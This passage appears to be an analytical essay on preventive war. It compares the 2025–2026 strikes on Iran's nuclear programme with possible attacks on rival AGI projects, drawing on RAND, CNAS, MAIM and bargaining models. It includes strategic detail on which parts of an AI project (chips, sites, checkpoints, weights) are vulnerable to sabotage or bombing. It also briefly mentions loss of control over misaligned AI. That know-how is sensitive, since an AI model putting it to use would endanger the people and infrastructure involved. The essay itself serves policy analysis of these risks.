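The American attack of June 2025 was a preventive strike in the narrow sense, aimed at three nuclear sites. Israel attacked a wider range of targets. Its strikes on missiles and commanders could have been meant to limit Iran's retaliation, but it also bombed the headquarters of state television and a Tehran prison that held political prisoners, neither of which had anything to do with building a bomb.

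In 2026 the United States and Israel openly targeted Iran's regime. Israel National News reports that Netanyahu announced the destruction of Khamenei's compound on the first day, promised to strike thousands of regime targets and urged Iranians to overthrow their rulers. Al-Monitor's *Trump says US aims to destroy Iran's military, topple government* (2026) interprets Trump's address as showing the same aim.

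But even a government that cared only about stopping an Iranian bomb might have wanted different rulers in Iran. Iran's scientists knew how to build centrifuges, and its uranium may have survived the first attack, so the country could have kept rebuilding its nuclear program.

Later American decisions suggest that the United States was willing to give up its aim of regime change in return for other things. In June it signed a memorandum with Iran's president, and by then its demands concerned the nuclear programme and the Strait of Hormuz. Pitt had been similarly flexible when he negotiated with the French republic.

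### The Shah, Pakistan and North Korea

Before 1979 the Shah planned to build more than twenty nuclear power reactors, with American and West German encouragement. American intelligence analysts thought in 1974 that he might seek a bomb if other countries did. The United States tried to restrict his access to plutonium, but it is not known to have considered bombing his programme. The contrast with the Islamic Republic supports the ideological explanation, but it exaggerates the effect of the revolution because the Shah's programme was also less advanced. He had no working enrichment plant and no stock of uranium close to weapons grade, so any resulting shift in power was smaller and further off.

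Pakistan is an Islamic republic that has never recognised Israel, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. One of its leading scientists, A. Q. Khan, sold Iran the designs for its first centrifuges. Yet neither Israel nor the United States bombed Pakistan's programme. Pakistan has not made Israel's destruction an aim of its policy, and it has not supplied weapons to groups on Israel's borders. In the 1980s the United States also needed its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. The case suggests that religion and a refusal to recognise Israel matter much less than hostile policies.

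North Korea comes closest to Iran in its hostility. Its communist government fought the United States, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The United States came close to attacking it in 1994 but did not, and has not attacked since. North Korean artillery can shell Seoul, the South Korean capital, and China might intervene in a war. Hezbollah's rockets gave Iran a similar, if smaller, means of retaliation until 2024.

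These comparisons support an explanation that combines shifting power with fear of ideology. Iran's enemies feared its nuclear programme more because they thought the regime was hostile, and the Iranian revolution was an important source of that hostility. The expected damage from a war probably protected North Korea from attack, as it had the Soviet Union and China.

### Preventive, pre-emptive or a war for regime change

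In *Statement by Ambassador Daniel Meron*, Israel's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament used the language of pre-emption, calling Iran's programmes "an existential and imminent threat". In his speech of 13 June, however, Netanyahu spoke of having "to thwart a danger before it is fully materialized", which is close to a definition of prevention. *Preventive versus pre-emptive strikes* (2025), by the consultancy 36th Parallel, classes both the Israeli and the American attacks of that month as preventive and therefore illegal. According to NoonPost, the political scientist Stacie Goddard says that Israeli leaders routinely call their strikes pre-emptive, although many look more like preventive wars.

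The United States and Israel defended the 2026 attack as anticipatory self-defence against Iran's nuclear programme, missiles and allied groups, according to IFAIR's *The Iran Strikes and the Limits of Self-Defense*. Critics replied that these were long-term dangers. Brincat and Naranjo Cáceres (2026), in *Neither preemptive nor legal, US‑Israeli strikes on Iran*, stress that the attack came during negotiations and conclude that it was neither pre-emptive nor lawful.

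Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued that the threat to American forces was imminent because Israel was about to attack Iran, and Iran would probably retaliate against American bases. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* examines this claim. The claim is somewhat plausible as a description of what American commanders expected that week. But the danger came from an ally's decision to attack, which the United States could have tried to stop. If Rubio's reasoning were enough, two allies could make any preventive war count as pre-emptive by having one of them plan to attack first.

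Under the definitions used here, the June 2025 attacks were preventive, and Iran's missile build-up was part of what Israel wanted to prevent. The 2026 war was partly preventive too, but it also aimed to overthrow the regime, which was much of what Trump and Netanyahu said they wanted.

### Iran's programme after the attacks

The attacks probably badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but they left outsiders much less able to measure what remained. In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not verify the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or find another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It could not rule out that some of the material had been diverted from peaceful use. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility, according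 to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

The number of centrifuges is also uncertain. Iran removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment in June 2022, and the IAEA (2025) says it can never fully reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran has made since. Croucher reports that Israel and the United States believe Iran moved thousands of centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, after the June 2025 strikes. Satellite images can neither confirm nor refute this, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Iran : Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible* (2026). Iran says there is no nuclear activity at the site. Trump said on 26 November that the United States had seen no "real activity" there, though he named it as a target if the strikes resumed.

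In May 2026, before the ceasefire collapsed, Vice-President JD Vance made a modest claim for the war, saying that the United States was "in a position where we could substantially set back" Iran's programme (Associated Press, *US and Iranian negotiators reach tentative deal to extend ceasefire*, WSVN). Iran had still not publicly agreed to give up its highly enriched uranium.

Whether Iran now wants a bomb more than before is harder to establish. In 2011 *After Prevention* predicted that an attack would lead Iran to hide its remaining work, strengthen its hardliners and make American promises of restraint less believable. Iran has hidden more since June 2025, but it still denies wanting a bomb, and there is no public evidence that its new leader has ordered one. Iraq's reaction to the 1981 raid is a reason for concern, but Iran is watched much more closely than Iraq was, and it would take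 a great risk by starting to build a weapon while its enemies were ready to bomb again.

The attacks have also given Iran a reason to distrust any deal. Talks in 2025 and early 2026 ended in American and Israeli strikes. The Iranian academic Foad Izadi expects "the cycle of attack, ceasefire, negotiation and attack" to repeat, according to Iran International's *Iran’s Hormuz leverage complicates Trump victory claims*. If Iran's leaders agree with him, they will doubt that giving up their uranium would bring lasting safety. The United States and Israel now have a commitment problem of their own, because they can't easily convince a weaker Iran that they will not attack it again. On 15 November 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would not return to the bombed sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions had been met.

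## Whether advanced AI would shift power enough to provoke an attack

Until June 2025, inspectors could weigh Iran's enriched uranium and calculate how many bombs it would make. Nobody can measure a country's progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) in that way, and experts disagree about how much power AGI would bring. But a government that expected a rival to gain a lot of power from AGI would have the usual motive for a preventive attack.

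Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined how strong that motive might be. They asked what rapid progress towards AGI would mean for peace between states, without trying to settle the technical debate about AGI. RAND later published a revised version.

### RAND's framework

According to Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, the framework has four main variables:

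- the character of the expected shift in power;
- how effective the possible preventive measures would be;
- what those measures would cost;
- how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is.

Conflict here includes both war and excessive demands that the rival might make once it is stronger, so the last variable is close to the hostility estimate, h.

To extend the bargaining example, suppose A's share of the disputed good is worth 7, and a hostile B could use its new technology to cut that to 1. If h is the chance that B is hostile, A can expect to lose 6h by waiting. A strike would have a chance e of stopping B, but A would lose 2 by carrying it out. The strike would reduce A's expected loss from B by 6eh, so A would gain from striking only if 6eh is more than 2.

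If the strike is certain to work, it is worthwhile once h exceeds one in three, the same threshold as for a nuclear weapon. If it has an even chance of working, h must exceed two in three. If A also thinks the technology has only an even chance of giving B such power, the strike isn't worthwhile even if B is certainly hostile.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. One apparent reason is that several doubtful conditions have to hold at once. Clark reports that they think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage. The danger is greater still if leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to develop AGI to keep its advantage.

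### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

The revised version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* analyses three scenarios for preventive military action and concludes that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent one. The bargaining logic offers some possible reasons for this.

A state that wants to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, because the leading project may fail or bring less power than people expected. The state would also be attacking a rival at least as advanced as itself, and it has less drastic alternatives, such as speeding up its own work or trying to steal the leader's. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets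 it first.

A state that already has AGI knows much better how valuable AGI is, and knows that others can probably build it too. If AGI has strengthened its armed forces, the state is also more likely to succeed in an attack and would lose less by attacking. This fits Schub's finding that preventive conflict is more likely between states with very unequal power.

But a state with a monopoly on AGI may not need to attack. If its AI keeps improving faster than its rival's, the rival's first AGI will shift power little. The state should be most tempted to attack when its advantage is large but about to end.

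From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, a position roughly like having a monopoly on AGI, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. A state with a monopoly on AGI would probably have even more reason for caution, because its main rival would already have nuclear weapons. The precedent supports Burdette and Demelash's view that war is improbable, but it is little help in judging whether the leader or the follower is more likely to start one.

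### Nuclear weapons and the size of the shift

The largest shift in power that analysts fear is the loss of nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the worry that AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a leak-proof missile defence. A state with such AI could threaten nuclear war without fearing retaliation.

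Fearon doubts that advanced AI would shift power enough to provoke an attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI will not make a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence possible against a well-prepared nuclear power. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody can test either under real conditions. The nuclear power can also use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons.

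A disarming strike is likely to destroy a large nuclear arsenal only if it is almost certain to destroy each weapon. If a rival had 200 nuclear weapons and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 13 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each one.

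The calculation assumes that each weapon survives or fails independently. A superintelligence might find one flaw that disabled the whole force, such as one in the system that transmits launch orders. Nobody can rule this out, but a government relying on such a flaw would be risking the destruction of its cities on a plan it had never been able to rehearse. Fearon's argument is therefore strong for AI that is only somewhat better than human experts, but weaker for superintelligence.

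Fearon allows that AGI might bring massive economic and conventional military advantages, but he thinks a state with those advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Even if he is right, AGI could shift power between nuclear states, since the state with those advantages might get its way more often in disputes over trade, allies or islands. By the logic of his own earlier work, a rival could want to attack now to avoid making those concessions later.

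The risk of nuclear war makes such an attack much less attractive. Suppose that A would lose 100 in a nuclear war, ten times the value of the whole disputed good, and that a strike is certain to stop B's project. The risk A should accept then depends on what it thinks a hostile B would do with AI.

| Chance that the strike leads to nuclear war | Strike pays if h exceeds (B would take most of the disputed good) | Strike pays if h exceeds (B would take most of the disputed good and also inflict losses of 100 on A) |
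|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 2% | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 10% | never pays | 0.11 |
| 50% | never pays | 0.49 |

A 4 per cent risk of nuclear war is enough to deter A if it fears only worse bargains, however hostile B is. If A fears destruction, it might accept an even chance of nuclear war once it thinks B is about as likely to be hostile as not. Burdette and Demelash describe the second case. In a passage that Clark quotes, they write that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they expected to end up at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them. The leaders would also have to believe that force could prevent this without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway.

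Nuclear weapons therefore reduce the danger of a preventive attack by limiting what a stronger rival could do and by making an attack on it now very risky. Both effects depend on leaders believing that deterrence will survive. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought its rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. That attack would be pre-emptive, but it could result from the same expectation that AI will undermine deterrence.

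### How fast power could shift

In Powell's model, states can avoid war by bargaining when power shifts slowly, but a sudden shift of the same size can lead to war. AI might cause a sudden shift through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up further research. If enough copies of such a system could do the work of human researchers, a small lead might become a large one within months.

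Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the early stages of this process are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but forecasts have since moved earlier, and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

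These are forecasts, and faster research does not necessarily mean a faster shift in power. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. An AI might design a better missile in a day, but the factory to make it could take years to build. That delay would give rivals time to respond, and might make the shift gradual enough for states to manage by bargaining.

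CNAS makes a broader version of this argument. A state that builds AGI would still have to apply it to particular valuable tasks, and do so more cheaply than by other means, before it gained wealth, power or influence. Sometimes this might prove unworkable. The think tank identifies five ways in which AGI could affect the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
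- influence over what people around the world read and hear;
- new military capabilities;
- misaligned AI, or loss of control over it, on a large scale;
- political effects that follow from the other changes.

Not all of these would favour the state with AGI. Loss of control could harm the country that built the system first, and rapid economic change could cause unrest there. A rival that expected such trouble would have a reason to wait.

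Intelligence is also hard to turn into power in war. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the advantage of having AGI first is easy to overestimate. Armies adapt to what their enemies do, which limits how easily even a perfect intelligence could win. The difficulties that make decisive victories rare in wars between great powers would remain.

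The strongest argument that even a slow shift in power could provoke an attack is economic. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that reinforces itself because the leader keeps reinvesting its gains in better AI and wider use of it. Such a lead might grow fairly slowly and still become almost impossible to close. By Powell's reasoning, slow growth would leave room for bargains at first, but a rival that expected the advantage to become permanent would have good reason to act before it did.

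The gap between the United States and China also matters. Anthropic, an American AI company, claims that China's models are close behind the leading ones. It says the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped China from evading chip export controls and from training its models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both measures, so its estimates need independent support.

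If China is only a few months behind the United States, it has less reason to attack, because it can expect to catch up soon. The same small gap would give an American government reason to fear losing any monopoly quickly. A two-year American lead would reduce that fear but give China more to fear. How much either country should worry depends on what AI can do in the meantime. Two years might matter little if progress is gradual, but could be decisive in an intelligence explosion.

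A very rapid shift in power could leave a rival no time for a preventive attack. If AI became decisive within weeks, the rival might not confirm what was happening and agree on a response before it was too late. The pressure to attack would then come earlier, when the rival expected such a shift but had only weak evidence for it.

### What a rival can see of a training run

A government can photograph a large data centre from a satellite and estimate how much electricity it uses. It can track chip sales and test the models a rival releases. But a photograph doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. It also doesn't show whether researchers have found a method that achieves the same result with far fewer chips.

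Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compare AI with nuclear technology. Nuclear programmes need distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, and they have a fairly narrow range of uses. Military and civilian AI, by contrast, are closely integrated and often work identically. Inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart, and few governments would allow that.

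AI development also has no event like a nuclear test to mark success. Other countries can detect the seismic and radioactive traces of a test, which show them that the weapon works. CNAS warns that AGI might emerge gradually and unobserved, making the stages of competition hard to tell apart. A forum post, *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, suggests that people will probably recognise only in hindsight when AI became decisive. The proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction, under which rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance, depends on governments noticing such a bid in time.

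Bas and Coe's model of nuclear programmes shows why the absence of a test matters. In the earlier example of a programme with an easy second stage, the watching state's suspicion never rose above 25 per cent, because it would have learned of a finished weapon. If the rival could instead finish unnoticed, then after five years without news the watching state should put the chance that the rival has already succeeded at 57 per cent.

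A rival that heard nothing from an AI project would therefore have less reason to feel reassured than if it heard nothing from a nuclear one. Debs and Monteiro argue that the threat of attack deters only investment that others can detect, and this applies to AI too. A government might attack a project that was still years from success, or attack too late to make any difference.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that doubts about AGI might especially strengthen the pressure to attack preventively, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is. The table above is consistent with both effects. If leaders fear only worse bargains, doubt about what AI can do makes it harder to justify an attack that would bring heavy losses. If they fear destruction, even a small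 chance of it may be enough to justify such an attack.

Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI in which states might misjudge one another. She argues that faster and more open development could make relations more stable by giving governments a common understanding of the risks. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself dangerous, because competitors are already neglecting safety and security to stay ahead. The theory of preventive war gives another reason to doubt Kreps's remedy, which is that faster progress would shorten the period of uncertainty but also make the shift in power more sudden. Openness would probably help more than speed, although a government that thinks it is in a race has little reason to be open.

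Rendall and colleagues also see a danger in how hard AI is to measure. They note that researchers' tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate, so two governments may disagree about which is stronger. One government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack has already compromised its forces. Both might then go to war expecting to win. This differs from the usual preventive war, in which the attacker expects its position to get worse.

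### A technology with many uses

Advanced AI would add to a rival's power in several ways. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint, criticises researchers for treating AI as a single capability when it changes the sources of national power themselves. The same model might help to design weapons, run factories and write software for spies. If an attacker crippled one of these uses, the rival could still grow stronger through the others.

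Unlike a half-built reactor, AI is highly fungible in Steven Lobell's terms, meaning that it can be put to many uses. A state that wanted to stop AI from adding to a rival's power would have to attack something all those uses depend on, such as the rival's supply of advanced chips, or accept a much wider war. Most of the uses are civilian, so the attack would damage the rival's hospitals and businesses as well as its army. That would make the attack less attractive and give the rival more reason to retaliate.

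But AI's fungibility also makes it more frightening to a rival. Governments cannot predict all its uses, so they may imagine a larger shift in power than they could show to be likely.

### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much as the technology, because leaders act on the power they expect it to bring. Fear that a rival will soon be able to carry out a disarming strike with AGI could lead to a preventive attack, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Conversely, leaders who dismissed AGI would have no reason to attack, even if it were about to transform the balance of power.

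In RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants had to advise the US government after the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, although it would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This suggests that belief in a first-mover advantage affects what officials recommend. The exercises are only indirect evidence about preventive attack, however, because the scenarios were imaginary and an aggressive response need not involve force.

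Beliefs about who would benefit from AGI can differ greatly. In the model used in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the country that comes second still gains something, because it can adopt the technology later. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect to be almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. A government that expects to gain even if it comes second would probably race or imitate its rival, while one that expects to be left almost powerless might consider force.

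It is unclear what Chinese and American leaders believe. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but, unlike in Silicon Valley, is not the central goal of the country's AI community. Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which sounds as if he believes in a decisive first-mover advantage but is weak evidence that he would go to war over AI.

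Clark notes that advisers who persuade government leaders that AI will be immensely powerful may also make preventive attacks more likely. But withholding the information would be hard to defend, because it would leave leaders unprepared for real dangers. Perry World House suggests that understanding AGI's limits in war would weaken the incentives for secrecy and for a highly accelerated race.

Analysts' reports can also influence what a rival fears. In one report, CNAS recommended that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented the report as a call for bombing, though it quoted the report's warning that such attacks would be the most dangerous option. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times,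 called the report "highly inflammatory" and suggested that its most extreme ideas might one day become American policy. A Chinese official who believed that would have a reason to hide the country's AI work, and American officials would then know even less about how close China was to AGI.

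## What strikes on data centres or training runs could achieve, and their price

An AI project needs a great deal of equipment that an enemy could destroy, but it also depends on knowledge and software that would survive the loss of any one building. An attacker would therefore have to know which losses would cause a long delay. Iraq's nuclear programme survived Israel's 1981 bombing of a reactor because Iraq still had its scientists and oil money.

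### The parts of an AI project

| Part | What its loss would do | How the project could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Stop the training and use of any models that ran on them | Buy more, or take them from other work |
| Power | Shut the data centre down | Repair the supply or move the work elsewhere |
| Buildings and cooling | Shut the data centre down for longer | Rebuild, probably over a year or more, or use other sites |
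| Staff | Slow new research | Rely on colleagues who know the same methods, and train others |
| Algorithms (methods of training and running models) | Very little | Use the copies on other computers and what the staff remember |
| Model weights | Undo all training since the last surviving copy | Restore that copy |

Chips and the sites that house them are the best targets for causing a long delay. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* says that training can use clusters of more than 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. It forecasts that a single run will soon need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. Ordinary cloud data centres could not easily take over such a run, because they don't have so many of these chips packed together.

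A developer could probably afford to replace a lost site. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) forecasts that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. A $40 billion site would equal about three weeks of that combined spending. But the developer would still have to wait for new chips and a large enough power supply.

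A delay is worth less to an attacker than a permanent stop. In the earlier example, A lost 2 by striking, and a hostile B could use its technology to take 6 from A. Suppose destroying B's main data centre only delayed B, and the delay spared A a quarter of the loss of 6. Even if B were certainly hostile, A would save only 1.5 by striking and lose 2. Striking might still be worthwhile if A could use the delay to overtake B or negotiate lasting limits.

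### A run in progress and a finished model

Developers regularly save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a fault. Suppose a run needs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and an attack on day 60 destroys all of them. If the developer has a recent copy elsewhere and 25,000 spare chips, it can do the remaining work in 120 days and finish 90 days late. Without a copy, it would have to start again and finish 330 days late. If it had a copy and could borrow 100,000 similar chips from a data centre that serves customers, it might lose only the time needed to move the work.

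A strike on a single site could therefore cause a long delay only if the developer had few other chips or kept every copy of the model's weights at that site. A developer that feared attack could easily store copies elsewhere. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

An attacker would rather strike before training ends. Afterwards, it would have to destroy every copy of the weights to eliminate the model, and the rival could use the model to help it retaliate, for instance by finding weaknesses in the attacker's computer networks. The attacker could still limit the model's use by destroying chips, because a rival would need a great many of them for AI to do the work of a million researchers.

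Other developers may also have acquired the model's capabilities. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes one possible world in which rivals can quickly copy a breakthrough through espionage, leaked weights or distillation (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one). In September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and two other Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the claim groundless and said distillation was common practice.

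If copying is that easy, a state that has fallen behind can catch up much more safely by copying the leader's model than by bombing the leader, and a leader gains less from bombing its rival. The lead will last longer and the motive for attack will be stronger if a copied model performs far worse than the original, or if a rival has too few chips to run it widely.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

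*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue in the paper that a state will not let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, and that it can prevent this because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. A state that knows rivals would sabotage its project has little reason to bid for dominance.

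"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of increasingly serious responses to a rival's AI projects. A state would first spy on those projects. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could covertly disrupt training, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Physical attacks on data centres would come next, followed by the threat of a wider war.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side threatens to retaliate if the other uses nuclear weapons. But an attack under MAIM would be preventive, because the target would have used no force and might not be planning to. Supporters hope the threat alone would deter a rival, as it does in Debs and Monteiro's model when the other side can see the investment.

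Oscar Delaney of the research institute IAPS separates the claim that MAIM already describes how great powers will behave from the claim that they ought to behave that way. He breaks the first into three steps:

- China expects to lose almost all its power if only the United States has superintelligence;
- China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months;
- the United States backs down instead of risking a world war.

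He gives the first step a probability of about 70 per cent, and each of the others about 60 per cent if the steps before it hold. The chance that all of them hold is then about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements, and small changes to them alter the result considerably. It would be about 51 per cent if each step had a probability of 80 per cent, and about 13 per cent if each had 50 per cent.

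Delaney uses the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur for simplicity, but the roles could be reversed. He also suggests that Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because Russia has no other way to compete in AI.

### Objections and replies

Analysts at RAND, IAPS and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, have criticised MAIM. They include Delaney and his colleague Peter Wildeford. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied, and Delaney's article collects arguments from both sides.

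Critics object first that nobody knows what should trigger sabotage. AI capabilities and computing power can grow a little at a time, unlike a nuclear launch, which is a single event. Even AI that improves itself, the most obvious trigger, could arrive gradually. A state could therefore keep enlarging its training runs without ever giving its rival a clear reason to act.

Defenders of MAIM can reply that an unclear threat still deters. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. A state could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show its rival what it objected to and leave time to negotiate. The reply is reasonable, but the comparison with aircraft makes MAIM look stronger than it is, because radar can show both sides that an aircraft has crossed a border,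 while two governments may disagree for months about whether an AI project is making a bid for dominance.

Sabotage may also fail to stop the work, because the United States could move AI projects into hardened underground data centres or split training among several sites. Defenders of MAIM answer that computing power is now concentrated, and that protecting it would take time the rival could use to catch up. A saboteur might also make the United States distrust its own models by tampering with them or by claiming to have done so.

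How easy sabotage is depends on how long a delay the attacker wants. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a warning of "a bad offense / defense mismatch" between Chinese attackers and American AI companies. The warning supports the claim that China could get into American systems, but causing a lasting delay is harder. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz, but Iran went on enriching uranium. A delay of six months or more would probably take repeated attacks, and the target would improve its defences after the first one.

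Repeated attacks would raise the risk of escalation. China might expect fierce retaliation, especially for missile strikes on American soil. AI data centres also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so an attack meant to slow the development of one model could look like the start of a general war. Defenders of MAIM reply that the United States would also want to avoid such a war, and could accept a joint slowdown that let it keep most of what it values. But the American government might prefer escalation to looking weak, or think that China was bluffing.

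The threat of sabotage might also make states race harder and in secret. If a project will become a target when it gets close to success, its owner has reason to finish before the rival notices. Delaney thinks a stable arrangement would depend on reliable ways to check what each side is doing. A saboteur might offer to limit its own AI work, since the target is unlikely to stop if its attacker keeps racing.

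Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that if states choose only once whether to sabotage each other, the equilibrium is for both to do so. To illustrate, suppose two states each get 3 a year if neither sabotages the other, and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each state does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

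If the two states expect to face the same choice every year, each can refrain for as long as the other does. This works if each values next year's benefits at least a third as much as this year's, since a state that cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later year. But if they expect the race to be decided this year, they have no later benefits to lose by cheating. Restraint is therefore hardest to maintain when leaders think superintelligence is close.

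### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another in Bahrain. Balents calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private companies' data centres, and describes it as retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps then published a target list naming dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies.

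TechRadar claims that the strikes knocked some American military systems offline, though it gives no details. Cloud companies usually spread their customers' work over several buildings so that the work can continue if one is lost. Striking more than one building in the same region weakens that protection, and customers who must keep their data in the country may have nowhere else to move it.

These attacks were part of a war that had already begun, and there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop anyone from developing advanced AI. American companies do most of that work outside the Gulf, so losing cloud centres there would barely slow the training of a leading model, though it would hurt the region's banks, businesses and perhaps armed forces. The closest nuclear parallel is Iraq's wartime bombing of Bushehr.

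The strikes show that a government at war may treat a foreign company's data centre as a target, and that drones can reach one. Because Iran was already under heavy bombardment, they are little evidence of whether a government at peace would start a war to halt a training run.

### The dispute over the CNAS report

*Superpowers and AGI*, the CNAS report that angered the Global Times, discussed several ways a state could respond if its rival had AGI or was about to get it. One option was to sabotage the rival's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report and had worked on national security in the Obama administration, thought this might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

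The last option was to destroy data centres with missiles and bombs. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that this option would carry the greatest risk of escalation. At an online event on 3 September 2026, he said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

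Press accounts differed over what Stokes had proposed. TechRadar referred to bombing in its headline, whereas Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, summarised the report as a call to begin preparing drills, which is closer to the exercise CNAS formally recommended.

Global Times called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that the global digital order would collapse once any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be treated as a strategic threat. It said the report had raised the idea of a "preemptive strike", though a strike on China before it had AGI would be preventive. *人工智能专家*, an item from the Chinese broadcaster 看看新闻 (2026), used the Chinese term for a preventive strike. Its headline quoted an AI expert who attributed the idea to American anxiety.

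*“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, concedes that a think tank's report is not government policy but says the report poisons the atmosphere. It quotes William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who called it extremely reckless to attack data centres over how China might or might not use them in future.

Stokes can fairly reply that a government should study a dangerous option before a crisis, when it has time to find out why the option might fail. Robert Johnson's 1964 study of China's nuclear sites did this and helped persuade American leaders not to attack. But that study was secret, whereas Chinese officials can read about Stokes's proposals.

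### The price between nuclear powers

A strike on a Chinese or American data centre would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. It might kill only a few people, particularly at a remote site. But the victim could not be sure the attacker would stop there, and might suspect that the real aim was to blind its forces before a larger strike. If the attacker used long-range missiles, the victim might not know whether they carried nuclear warheads until they landed.

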